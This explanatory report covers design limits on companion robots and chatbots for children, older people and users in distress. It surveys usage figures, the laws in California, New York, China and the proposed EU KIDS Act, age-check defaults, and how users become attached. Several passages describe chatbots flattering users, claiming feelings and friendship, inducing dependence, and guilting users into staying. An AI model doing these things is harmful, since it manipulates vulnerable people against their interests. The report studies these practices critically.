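# Design limits on companion robots and chatbots for vulnerable users

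## Companion systems, their vulnerable users and the four limits

Companion systems are robots and chatbots that carry on a continuing, personal and emotional conversation with their users. Some companies sell products for this purpose, while others sell general assistants that some people befriend anyway. The users include children, isolated older people, people with dementia and people in distress, who may not understand a warning label or may find it hard to stop using the system. Roboticists, standards bodies and lawmakers have therefore proposed design limits, which are rules about how a system may behave toward its user. Four kinds matter most: limits on forming social bonds, on adapting to the user, on influencing opinions and decisions, and on talking about anything beyond a stated purpose.

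### From a robot seal to ChatGPT

PARO, a robot baby seal, is the simplest of the well-known examples. Takanori Shibata began developing animal-like therapy robots at a Japanese research institute in 1993. According to the Japanese space agency's page *PARO for Emotional Support*, the seal went on sale in Japan in 2005 and became a certified medical device in the United States in 2009. It senses touch, light, sound and posture, answers to a name, and tends to repeat whatever it was doing when someone last stroked it. PARO does not speak, but it invites affection and adjusts itself to one person, two features that worry critics of talking machines.

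ElliQ, a small table-top robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, talks with its users. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes a 63-year-old user in Maryland whose ElliQ asks about her day and remembers her cat's name. The robot also shows users pictures of the Grand Canyon on virtual "trips" and signs them up for bingo with hundreds of others. It costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, though public agencies for older people in several US states give it out free. One man told Fortune (2026) that he sometimes has to tell the device to leave him alone for a while, but that he likes being remembered. Dor Skuler, the company's cofounder, argues in the AARP article that usefulness alone cannot relieve loneliness and that a machine has to provide "real companionship". A strict limit on social bonds would restrict the companionship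 his company sells.

Toys have followed, including soft animals from the American company Curio that talk to children as young as three through a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI have no body. The user picks or designs a character and chats with it as a friend, a partner or a figure from fiction. People also use the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions, though Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that their makers call such use rare.

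General-purpose chatbots may provide most AI companionship, whether or not it is a rare use of them. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of American adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Whether a rule covers ChatGPT depends on how it defines a companion. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, define AI companions as chatbots built for personalised and emotionally engaging interaction. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, include any AI system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended. In JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), the Virginia legislature's technology commission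 prefers the wider definition, arguing that the risks come from the underlying technology and design features that both kinds of product share. The survey figures support that choice, since a rule for products marketed as companions would probably miss most of the people it was meant for. But a rule based on the wider definition would also cover ChatGPT when people use it for tax advice.

### How a companion produces a reply

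When a widower types to his companion app that he cannot sleep, software run by the operator, the company that provides the app, adds other text to his message before sending it to the language model. The combined text begins with persona instructions, which give the character a name, a temperament and perhaps a relationship to the user, such as an old friend. The conversation so far comes next. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the software has to supply the earlier messages every time, and it shortens or drops the oldest ones when space runs out. The software may also search notes from previous weeks and add a few details, such as his wife's name and the month she died. Using what a user said in an earlier conversation in a later one is called persistent memory.

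The model then extends the text a fragment of a word at a time, choosing from the continuations it calculates to be likely. Two rounds of training shape those calculations. The developer first trains the model on a very large body of books, websites and other writing, from which it learns the patterns of human language, including the language of affection. People then compare or rate sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind they prefer more probable. Raters often like warmth and agreement, which is one source of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or praise users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Before the reply reaches the widower, safety filters may check his message and the draft for signs of suicidal intent or for sexual content, then block the draft or add a helpline number. A talking robot works in much the same way, but it uses speech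 recognition to take in what the user says and responds with a voice, lights or movement.

How firmly a limit holds depends on where in this chain the operator places it. An operator that wants no memory between sessions can switch off the search through stored notes, so the model does not receive the earlier conversations. An instruction never to express love is weaker. It makes such replies less likely but does not rule them out, because even the developers cannot know in advance how a model will answer, as JCOTS points out.

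### Who is vulnerable, and how many people use these systems

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, illness, isolation or present distress makes them easier to harm or sway, or less able to leave. Some vulnerability lasts for years, as in childhood, or permanently, as in dementia. *Are friends electric?* (Prescott and Robillard, 2020), a review of research on human-robot relationships, cites cases in which young children and older adults with cognitive impairment were unsure whether a social robot was alive. Other vulnerability comes from a situation, such as a bereavement, a crisis or a lonely winter. One respondent to the Elon survey described living in isolation because of ill health and relying on AI for company. Another used it to vent suicidal feelings without fear of judgement.

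Operators can plan for lasting vulnerability, at least in principle. They can use age assurance, which is any method of establishing whether a user is a minor, and care home staff know their residents' diagnoses. Grief shows only in the conversation, if at all, and an adult who signed up in good spirits may be in a very different state six months later. Rules that protect only minors exclude these adults. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and recommends protecting all users against the most extreme harms.

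Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship depend heavily on the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support or advice. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 4% used them for companionship. The Elon survey, conducted in May, put the share at 27% of adult internet users, but it counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI for company when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure. Within the Elon group, 31% called their chatbot a friend, 24% would miss it a lot if they could no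 longer discuss personal matters with it, and 11% would rather talk to AI than to friends or family.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports a much higher figure. In its poll of 1,000 adults, 35% had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Given Character.AI's small share in the Elon survey, the 35% is hard to believe unless many respondents counted ChatGPT as a companion app.

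Survey results vary more with age than with question wording. In Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, compared with 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship, the shares are 7% and 1%. Roughly three-quarters of the oldest group never use a chatbot. Yet older people are the main market for companion robots, and an agency, a relative or a care home often chooses the robot.

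The best recent source on children is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot. Of those who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of these sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do. Among those who felt lonely often or sometimes, 45% had discussed such things with AI, compared with 31% of the rest. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children seek out AI. Only 5% of children would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else, but 14% of those who often feel lonely would.

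Other figures for teenagers differ widely. Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of teenagers had used AI companions, a looser category. The narrower questions are more useful for judging design limits because they measure reliance, not just use.

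### What each limit switches off

The four limits act on different parts of a system's behaviour.

- A limit on social bonds removes or tones down social cues, the features such as a voice, a name or a worried face that lead people to treat a machine as a person. A companion app under this limit greets a returning user without claiming to have missed her.
- A limit on adaptation restricts personalisation, the changing of replies to fit what the system has learned about one user. A chatbot might discard at the end of each session the fact that its user has just been divorced.
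- A limit on influence restricts attempts to change what users think or do, and above all manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. A user who asks how to vote gets the candidates' positions and no recommendation.
- A limit on purpose confines the conversation to a stated task. A robot that gives medication reminders, on hearing about a quarrel with a daughter, replies that it cannot help with that and suggests a person who might.

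Influence is already a concern, since 41% of the Elon group had consulted AI on major financial questions and 11% on whom or what to vote for. The limits also overlap, because a system that remembers a user's divorce can use that knowledge to console them, flatter them or sell them something.

Design limits restrict how a companion app behaves towards its users. Two more familiar kinds of rule are content bans, which forbid material such as sexual messages or advice on self-harm, and disclosure duties, which require the app to tell users that they are talking to software. An app could obey both and still beg a fifteen-year-old who says at one in the morning that she is going to bed to stay, because it gets so lonely at night. Only a design limit would cover that reply. JCOTS advises legislators to target design features rather than content, and it names sycophancy, human-like presentation,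 the prolonging of conversations and weak ways of ending them. It also concedes that there is little evidence so far of a general causal link between such features and emotional harm. Lawmakers in New York, China and the European Union have used all three kinds of rule, in different proportions.

### The 2010 principles and the first standard

The idea predates the chatbots. In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and physical sciences and one for arts and humanities, brought together roboticists, lawyers, social scientists and artists, who drafted five rules for people who design, sell and use robots. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published the rules in *Principles of robotics*. Under the fourth rule, robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and their machine nature should be transparent. A version for the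 general public includes the phrase "the illusion of emotions and intent". Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics that the greatest moral hazard was robots' charisma and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines.

The group found this rule the hardest to word, for reasons that appear in its commentary. Its members welcomed robot toys as company for people who cannot keep a pet, but worried that a manufacturer could later claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge its attached owner for them. They also accepted that a robot may give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is, perhaps through a public register. The rule therefore both limits exploitation and requires disclosure. Disclosure does little for a person with dementia,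 who may be unable to find out what the robot is or to remember it afterwards.

The principles then went into BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), the British standard known as BS 8611. It lists 20 ethical hazards, among them deception, addiction and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as human), and advises designers on how to reduce each. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) apply this method to an imaginary talking teddy bear. To reduce the risk that a child comes to believe the bear has feelings for her, they propose a chatbot that never produces phrases such as "I like you". To reduce obsessive play, they suggest a function by which the bear "needs to sleep now". They would remove that function altogether because parents might come to rely on the bear as a child minder. Winfield and Winkle worked out these design limits on paper, for a kind of toy that Curio now sells.

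BS 8611 is not binding on its own. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* explains that the standard offers guidance and that a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. BSI (2023) revised the standard to help users identify ethical risks better, but still describes it as guidance.

### Tools, bounded bonds or free choice

People who accept that vulnerable users need some protection disagree about its aim, and their views fall into three broad groups. On the tools-only view, which builds on Boden and colleagues' statement that robots are "simply tools", a machine should do its job without inviting anyone to love it. Boden's 2010 group did not go that far, and spoke kindly of robot pets. On the second view, bonds are acceptable within limits. Prescott and Robillard observe that people value unequal relationships, such as those with animals, and think the ethical risk rises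 as a relationship with a robot becomes more intense, more competitive or more favourable to the robot. On the third view, users decide for themselves, starting from protective default settings that they can change.

Free choice has obvious appeal for competent adults, but a person can want two conflicting things at once. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now and also wants to quit. A companion that always grants the immediate wish does not help the smoker quit.

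## Which laws impose such limits, and on whose behalf

Most lawmakers have divided users by age. In the American states and in a European Commission proposal, children get a restricted chatbot, while adults get the ordinary one, usually with a notice that it is software and a referral to a helpline if they mention suicide. China has gone further by forbidding operators to induce emotional dependence in users of any age. Unlike the British standard BS 8611, the American and Chinese rules bind operators and carry penalties, but they differ in which products they cover, what triggers a duty and who can punish a breach.

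### California's two laws

California began with SB 243, a law on disclosure and suicide prevention. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), it covers AI systems with a natural-language interface that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law firm ZwillGen reads the definition as covering any system that can serve a user's social or emotional needs, so it probably includes ChatGPT.

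Some duties under SB 243 protect users of every age. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, an operator may not let its chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to a crisis line, and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists further duties for known minors, including periodic reminders to take a break and the prevention of sexually explicit material. An injured user can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2026). JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* adds that operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. Apart from the break reminders, none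 of these provisions limits how a chatbot behaves toward its user in an ordinary conversation.

In 2025 Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, a companion bill on children's chatbots. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" but objected to keeping young people away from AI tools altogether. He promised to work on a new bill the following year.

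That bill became SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving advice from ChatGPT. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* records votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support.

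Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. It must switch off persistent memory and push notifications by default, and limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. The operator must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour, from encouraging self-harm to simulating romantic interest and flattering the child excessively. If it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

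Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it is serious distress. Independent auditors must check compliance by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, which probably covers most specialist companion apps.

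SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027 with the state's other new laws, six months before the replacement duties begin.

### New York's default for everyone

New York's law, S9051B, is stricter and starts sooner. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier state law requires operators of companion chatbots to respond to suicidal statements and remind users that they are talking to a computer. S9051B covers more products. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in writing or sound. That includes ChatGPT. It also seems to include Curio's toys, and ElliQ if a language model produces its speech,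 but not PARO, which does not speak.

The bill lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A few concern content, such as sexual material and the promotion of self-harm, but most concern behaviour, including claiming to have human emotions, flattering the user and using personal details from earlier sessions. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

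An operator may offer these features to a user only if it does not know that the user is under 18 and has used a permitted method to establish that the user is an adult. An operator that has not checked any user's age must therefore give every user in New York the restricted version. The bill exempts customer service, research and technical assistance systems that cannot respond on other topics, as well as tools that a business uses internally.

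The attorney general enforces the law, and the bill gives families no separate right to sue. Remedies include penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, the surrender of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The bill does not specify whether violations are counted by message, user or feature. For a fault that reached 100,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $25,000 if the fault counted as one violation and $2.5 billion if each child counted as one.

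The prohibited behaviours are also vague. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, points out that several categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, calls the law the strongest in the country on children's AI safety. Both may be right, since operators who are unsure what is prohibited have a reason to be more cautious than the law requires.

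NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, is challenging two related New York laws as violations of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) announced a suit on 13 November over compulsory warning messages on websites. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports another against the SAFE for Kids Act, the social media law from which S9051B borrows its age-checking methods. If that suit succeeded, operators might still have to check ages, because S9051B sets its own standard for any period when the borrowed rules are not in effect. Neither suit targets S9051B, but several of its limits restrict the words a chatbot may produce, which invites a similar challenge.

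### The other states and the federal government

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026, before New York Governor Hochul signed S9051B. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists the laws in New York, California and Hawaii as already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to tell users they are talking to AI and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to help. Most cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over time, but five cover anything that simulates human conversation.

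Ten of the twelve laws add duties toward minors. Operators generally have to take reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulation and emotional dependence, and give parents some control. These duties usually apply when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Connecticut is stricter and bars operators from offering a minor a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. An operator there could therefore break the law before its chatbot had harmed anyone.

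States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults. Such suits can protect adults, but only after the fact, and they do not set design requirements for other operators in advance.

A federal statute could displace the state laws, which is known as pre-emption. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that they were increasingly doing so. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House offered Congress a deal in which it would block state AI laws and in return pass federal measures on children's online safety and age verification. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory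 Standard* describes a narrower proposal from two House members to bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A law on AI companions might survive that wording, because it regulates the product people use and not the development of the underlying model. On 28 October the Associated Press still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess and limit the risks of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

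### China and the European Union

China's Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The Measures cover services for the Chinese public that simulate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these involve no such interaction. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to companies based abroad.

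Some of the rules protect all users. Operators may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. They may not design a service to replace real social interaction. They must remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use and let them leave as soon as they ask. Minors get further protection, including an outright ban on virtual partners and relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service.

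In China, an operator must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities before it opens a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. App stores must check that it has done so before they list the app. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when a violation endangers life and health. That would be negligible for ByteDance, whose Doubao, the country's largest consumer AI app, had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026. Suspension or removal from the app stores is a much more serious penalty.

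In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç found no EU framework specific to AI companions, though general laws such as the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and data protection law may apply. The AI Act prohibits some manipulative and exploitative practices, but Roeingh (2026) argues in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that its drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

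On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Roeingh explains that Article 14 would apply to both AI companions and general chatbots if minors can use them. Operators could not simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They could not reuse by default what a minor had said in earlier conversations, unless safety required it. They would have to assess risks before launch and, unless they were small firms, keep monitoring afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch on an embedded companion automatically or encourage minors to use it.

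The proposal has no force until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text, and Parliament has already shown interest in a different approach. Its resolution *Protection of minors online* (2025), which passed by 483 votes to 82, covers children's safety across online services. Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors* summarises the members' proposal to set a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree. This would stop most younger children from using AI companions, whereas Article 14 would change the product and still let them use it.

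The table compares the laws by the people they protect and by the four design limits. The EU row follows Roeingh's account of Article 14, and the last row follows the survey by Tobey and colleagues.

| Law | Protected group | Social bonds | Adaptation | Influence | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | No | No | No | Exemption only |
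| California SB 1119 | Children, or everyone if the operator does not establish age | Yes | Yes | Partly | Exemption only |
| New York S9051B | Everyone not established to be an adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exemption only |
| China's Interim Measures | All users, with stricter rules for minors | Partly for adults, yes for minors | Partly | Yes | Exemption only |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Minors | Yes | Yes | Only through the rule on dependence | No |
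| Other US state laws | Mostly known or suspected minors | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Exemption, except in Hawaii |

No law in the table requires a companion to keep to a stated purpose. Where lawmakers use that limit at all, they exempt operators whose chatbots can do only one job from the other rules.

### How age checks decide who gets the restricted version

To establish a user's age, operators can ask for a date of birth, inspect an identity document or estimate age from a face or from behaviour. OpenAI, for example, may move ChatGPT users whom it judges likely to be under 18 into a version for teenagers. Operators can also get age information from other systems. Under another Californian law, an app must request the user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or the app store, so that each app doesn't have to collect its own documents.

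The rule for users of unknown age matters as much as the method of checking age. Suppose a 14-year-old and a 70-year-old woman both open a new chatbot, and neither mentions her age. In a state where duties depend on the operator's knowledge, both get the full version, and the operator has little reason to ask their ages because an answer could create duties. A "reason to know" standard weakens the incentive not to ask, since a child who complains about her eighth-grade teacher has already given a fairly clear clue. Colorado goes further and requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age. Georgia also requires such efforts, but only where the risk that a child could reach sexual features justifies them.

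New York reverses the default by giving users the restricted version until the operator has established that they are adults. A user's word is enough to show that she is a minor but not that she is an adult. If the borrowed rules on age checks are not in effect, operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. They must delete the information collected for the check immediately afterwards, unless the law requires them to keep it. Under California's SB 1119, operators must either find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children.

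Making the full version the default leaves children unprotected if the operator fails to identify them, while making the restricted version the default denies adults who cannot or will not prove their age features they may want. California's age signal makes age checks easier but probably cannot identify a child who borrows a parent's tablet.

Even compulsory identification has gaps. Chinese apps can tie an account to a national identity or phone number, but Just Security reports that minors get round this by using an adult's details. It also found that the privacy policy of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, said only that the company "may" require age verification. Members of the European Parliament supported age checks but warned that platforms must still make their services safe by design.

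An age check protects children only from the features behind it. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* describes a British debate over whether to require age checks only for features designed for sexual interaction. Such a rule could exclude ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, even though people can become dependent on them without any sexual content.

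### Adults whom no check identifies

An operator cannot tell from a date of birth whether a user has dementia, is grieving or is in despair. Identifying dementia at sign-up would require medical records or a cognitive test. Most adults would resent the request, and the result would go out of date as the disease progressed. An operator could instead look for signs in the conversation, such as the same question asked six times in an hour. Tobey and colleagues do not list a duty to look for such signs among the common features of the state laws.

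New York's law may protect some of these adults by accident. A man with dementia who never completes the age check will get the restricted chatbot, but if his daughter completes it for him, he will get the full one. If the companion robot ElliQ also falls within the law's definition, its operator must establish that customers in their eighties are adults before the robot can act as their friend.

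China's Measures treat older people as a separate group, but mostly require operators to give them information. Operators must offer guidance on healthy use, display prominent risk warnings and respond promptly to requests for help. A capable 75-year-old may find the warnings useful or merely annoying, but someone with advanced dementia may not understand them. The Measures set no stricter limit on the relationship a chatbot can offer a person in that condition.

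The laws give more protection to adults in crisis, provided they express their distress. All twelve American states with such laws require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, whatever the user's age. Several also cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence toward others. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving details of a helpline, Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practice in deciding how to intervene further. In China, an operator that detects a threat to life must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it should have collected at registration.

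These protocols apply only in emergencies. They usually direct the user to other help, and generally do not put the chatbot into the restricted mode that a child would get. A widower who talks to his companion for six hours a night without mentioning suicide triggers no required response in most American states. In China he would get time reminders, and the chatbot's operator would have to warn him if it noticed signs of excessive dependence.

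### Limits for some users or for all

If a law bars operators from inducing dependence in any user, they do not need to identify which users are vulnerable because they are 15, bereaved or losing their memory. Just Security argues on these grounds that American lawmakers should treat emotional dependence as a risk for people of all ages, with requirements built into product design and enforced before harm accumulates.

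Such a limit is harder to apply, however. Just Security concedes that one person's harmless comfort is another's dependence, and that China leaves much of the judgement to operators. The safety assessment has no separate category for dependence and captures it only indirectly, for example through data on how long people use the service. When the Measures took effect, the biggest platforms closed the characters that users had built rather than try to measure dependence. China's experience shows that a government can impose an all-ages limit quickly, but not yet that the limit reduces dependence. Users can also move to smaller apps that have not complied.

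Limits for a flagged group can be stricter and more precise because they restrict fewer people. New York can forbid a chatbot to claim a personal relationship with a child. The same rule for all adults would end Replika's main business, and many of its customers would object. China's drafters treated the two groups differently in a single law, banning virtual partners for minors and setting a looser standard for adults.

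### The case for leaving adults alone

Many people think that a capable adult should be free to love a chatbot, even if others find it sad or unwise. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that a person's own good is not sufficient reason to coerce him. Adults are allowed to drink, gamble and stay in bad marriages. They also know better than a legislator what a nightly conversation is worth to them, and an isolated man may have nobody else to talk to.

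The figures that Just Security cites in favour of wider rules partly support this objection. In one study, nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had used chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those users found it helpful. Other research suggests that even brief exchanges can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older people. Users' ratings are weak evidence of benefit, since people can enjoy something that is bad for them. But they show that a strict limit would take away something users value, and Just Security gives no comparable figure for adults harmed by companion chatbots.

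A rule that treats everyone over a certain age or with a certain diagnosis as incapable would also restrict many people who can decide for themselves, and could insult them. Someone in the early stages of dementia may understand exactly what a robot is and still want its company.

The usual reply is that a user's capability can change, as when someone is bereaved months after signing up. Mill himself allowed for this. He thought we should generally warn a person about a dangerous bridge and let him cross, but he made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too agitated or absorbed to reflect. Many people who talk to a chatbot at their worst moments will be in that last group.

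Both arguments apply more strongly to some limits than to others. Few capable adults would choose a companion that makes them feel guilty for leaving or uses their grief to sell them an upgrade. Forbidding such tactics takes almost nothing from them, so a law can ban the tactics for everyone without identifying who is vulnerable. But many adults want a companion with memory, affection and a consistent character, and may benefit from these features, so a protective default that adults can change respects their choice better than a ban.

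If users can change a default limit, they can also change it during a crisis. A delay would help, for example by making a user wait until the next day to remove her own time limit. It would do little for someone with dementia, who might need a relative or carer to control the settings, as parents do under California's law. The relative or carer could then decide how much affection the machine may show, and might choose whatever kept the person quiet.

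## Limits on simulated feelings and relationships

How well a limit on social bonds works depends on how people become attached to a chatbot and how much a rule about wording can affect that process.

### How a user becomes attached

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, trace teenagers' attachment to three features of the conversation. The chatbot responds to what the user has just said, seems to carry on from earlier conversations, and seems like someone because of its name, manner and stated feelings. Together these features make the exchange feel mutual to the user, which they call perceived reciprocity. They based this account on Reddit posts and have not tested it by experiment, but it helps show where a limit could act. Only a refusal to discuss personal matters would do much to reduce the first feature. Limits on memory affect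 the second, and limits on social bonds mainly affect the third.

An operator can remove social cues such as a voice, a first name or an "oh no" at bad news, but even in a plain text box, fluent and relevant replies are a strong social cue.

People grow attached to a chatbot by exchanging personal disclosures with it. Experiments reviewed by Namvarpour and colleagues found that people confide more in a chatbot that appears to confide in them. In the trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a text chatbot disclosed about as much as its users did. Designers can stop a chatbot from inventing a personal past, but users can still confide in it and receive support, which may be enough for some people to become attached. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) described becoming dependent after telling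 a chatbot their problems and receiving its support.

A companion app is also available at any hour. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample valued getting support without waiting for permission, an appointment or another person. Another had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. An operator can delete "I'm always here" from the replies, but the app will still be available all night unless the operator also restricts its hours.

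When a chatbot claims to have feelings, users can feel a sense of duty toward it. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it was not real. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who put off the next conversation for a day, troubled by how the companion would go on if the user could no longer talk to it. Some companion apps use such claims to discourage people from leaving. A design limit removes these claims, but users can still imagine feelings that the chatbot never mentions.

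A chatbot that claims to be a friend or partner implies that the user can expect loyalty and a shared future. Users may keep calling it a friend or partner even if a limit stops the chatbot from using those words. Many people in the Elon University survey called their chatbot a friend, although most respondents had used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market as a friend.

### One reply, rewritten

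Suppose a 14-year-old writes at eleven on a Friday night that her whole class is at a party and nobody invited her. The table begins with a warm reply and removes one cue in each row.

| Cue removed | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "Oh no, it hurts me to hear that. I got left out all the time at school. But I'm your best friend, and I'm here all night. Do you want to tell me what happened?" |
| Claim to be a friend | "Oh no, it hurts me to hear that. I got left out all the time at school. I'm here all night. Do you want to tell me what happened?" |
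| Invented past | "Oh no, it hurts me to hear that. I'm here all night. Do you want to tell me what happened?" |
| Claim to feel | "Oh no, that sounds really painful. I'm here all night. Do you want to tell me what happened?" |
| Promise of availability | "Oh no, that sounds really painful. Do you want to tell me what happened?" |
| Human manner | "Being left out is painful for many people. This program can suggest ways to raise it with a classmate." |

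The first four removals take out three falsehoods and a promise that she need never be without the chatbot. The remaining text is still kind and still invites her to confide in a machine. The last removal takes out most of the warmth and is harder to justify, because "oh no" deceives hardly anyone. None of the removals makes the chatbot ask whether anyone at home is still up, as a sensible adult might. A limit on social cues only removes content, so an operator that wants its chatbot to point lonely children toward other people has to require that separately.

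Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested a similar contrast on 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each child read two conversations, matched in length, in which a chatbot answered a student whose group had ignored her ideas. One chatbot said that it cared and would always listen. The other pointed out that AI has no feelings and talked about what helps students in general. On five-point scales, the children rated their emotional closeness at 3.62 for the warm chatbot and 2.83 for the plain one. They also found the warm chatbot more human-like, likeable and trustworthy. Every child rated both versions, in random order, so the difference in style probably caused the difference in ratings.

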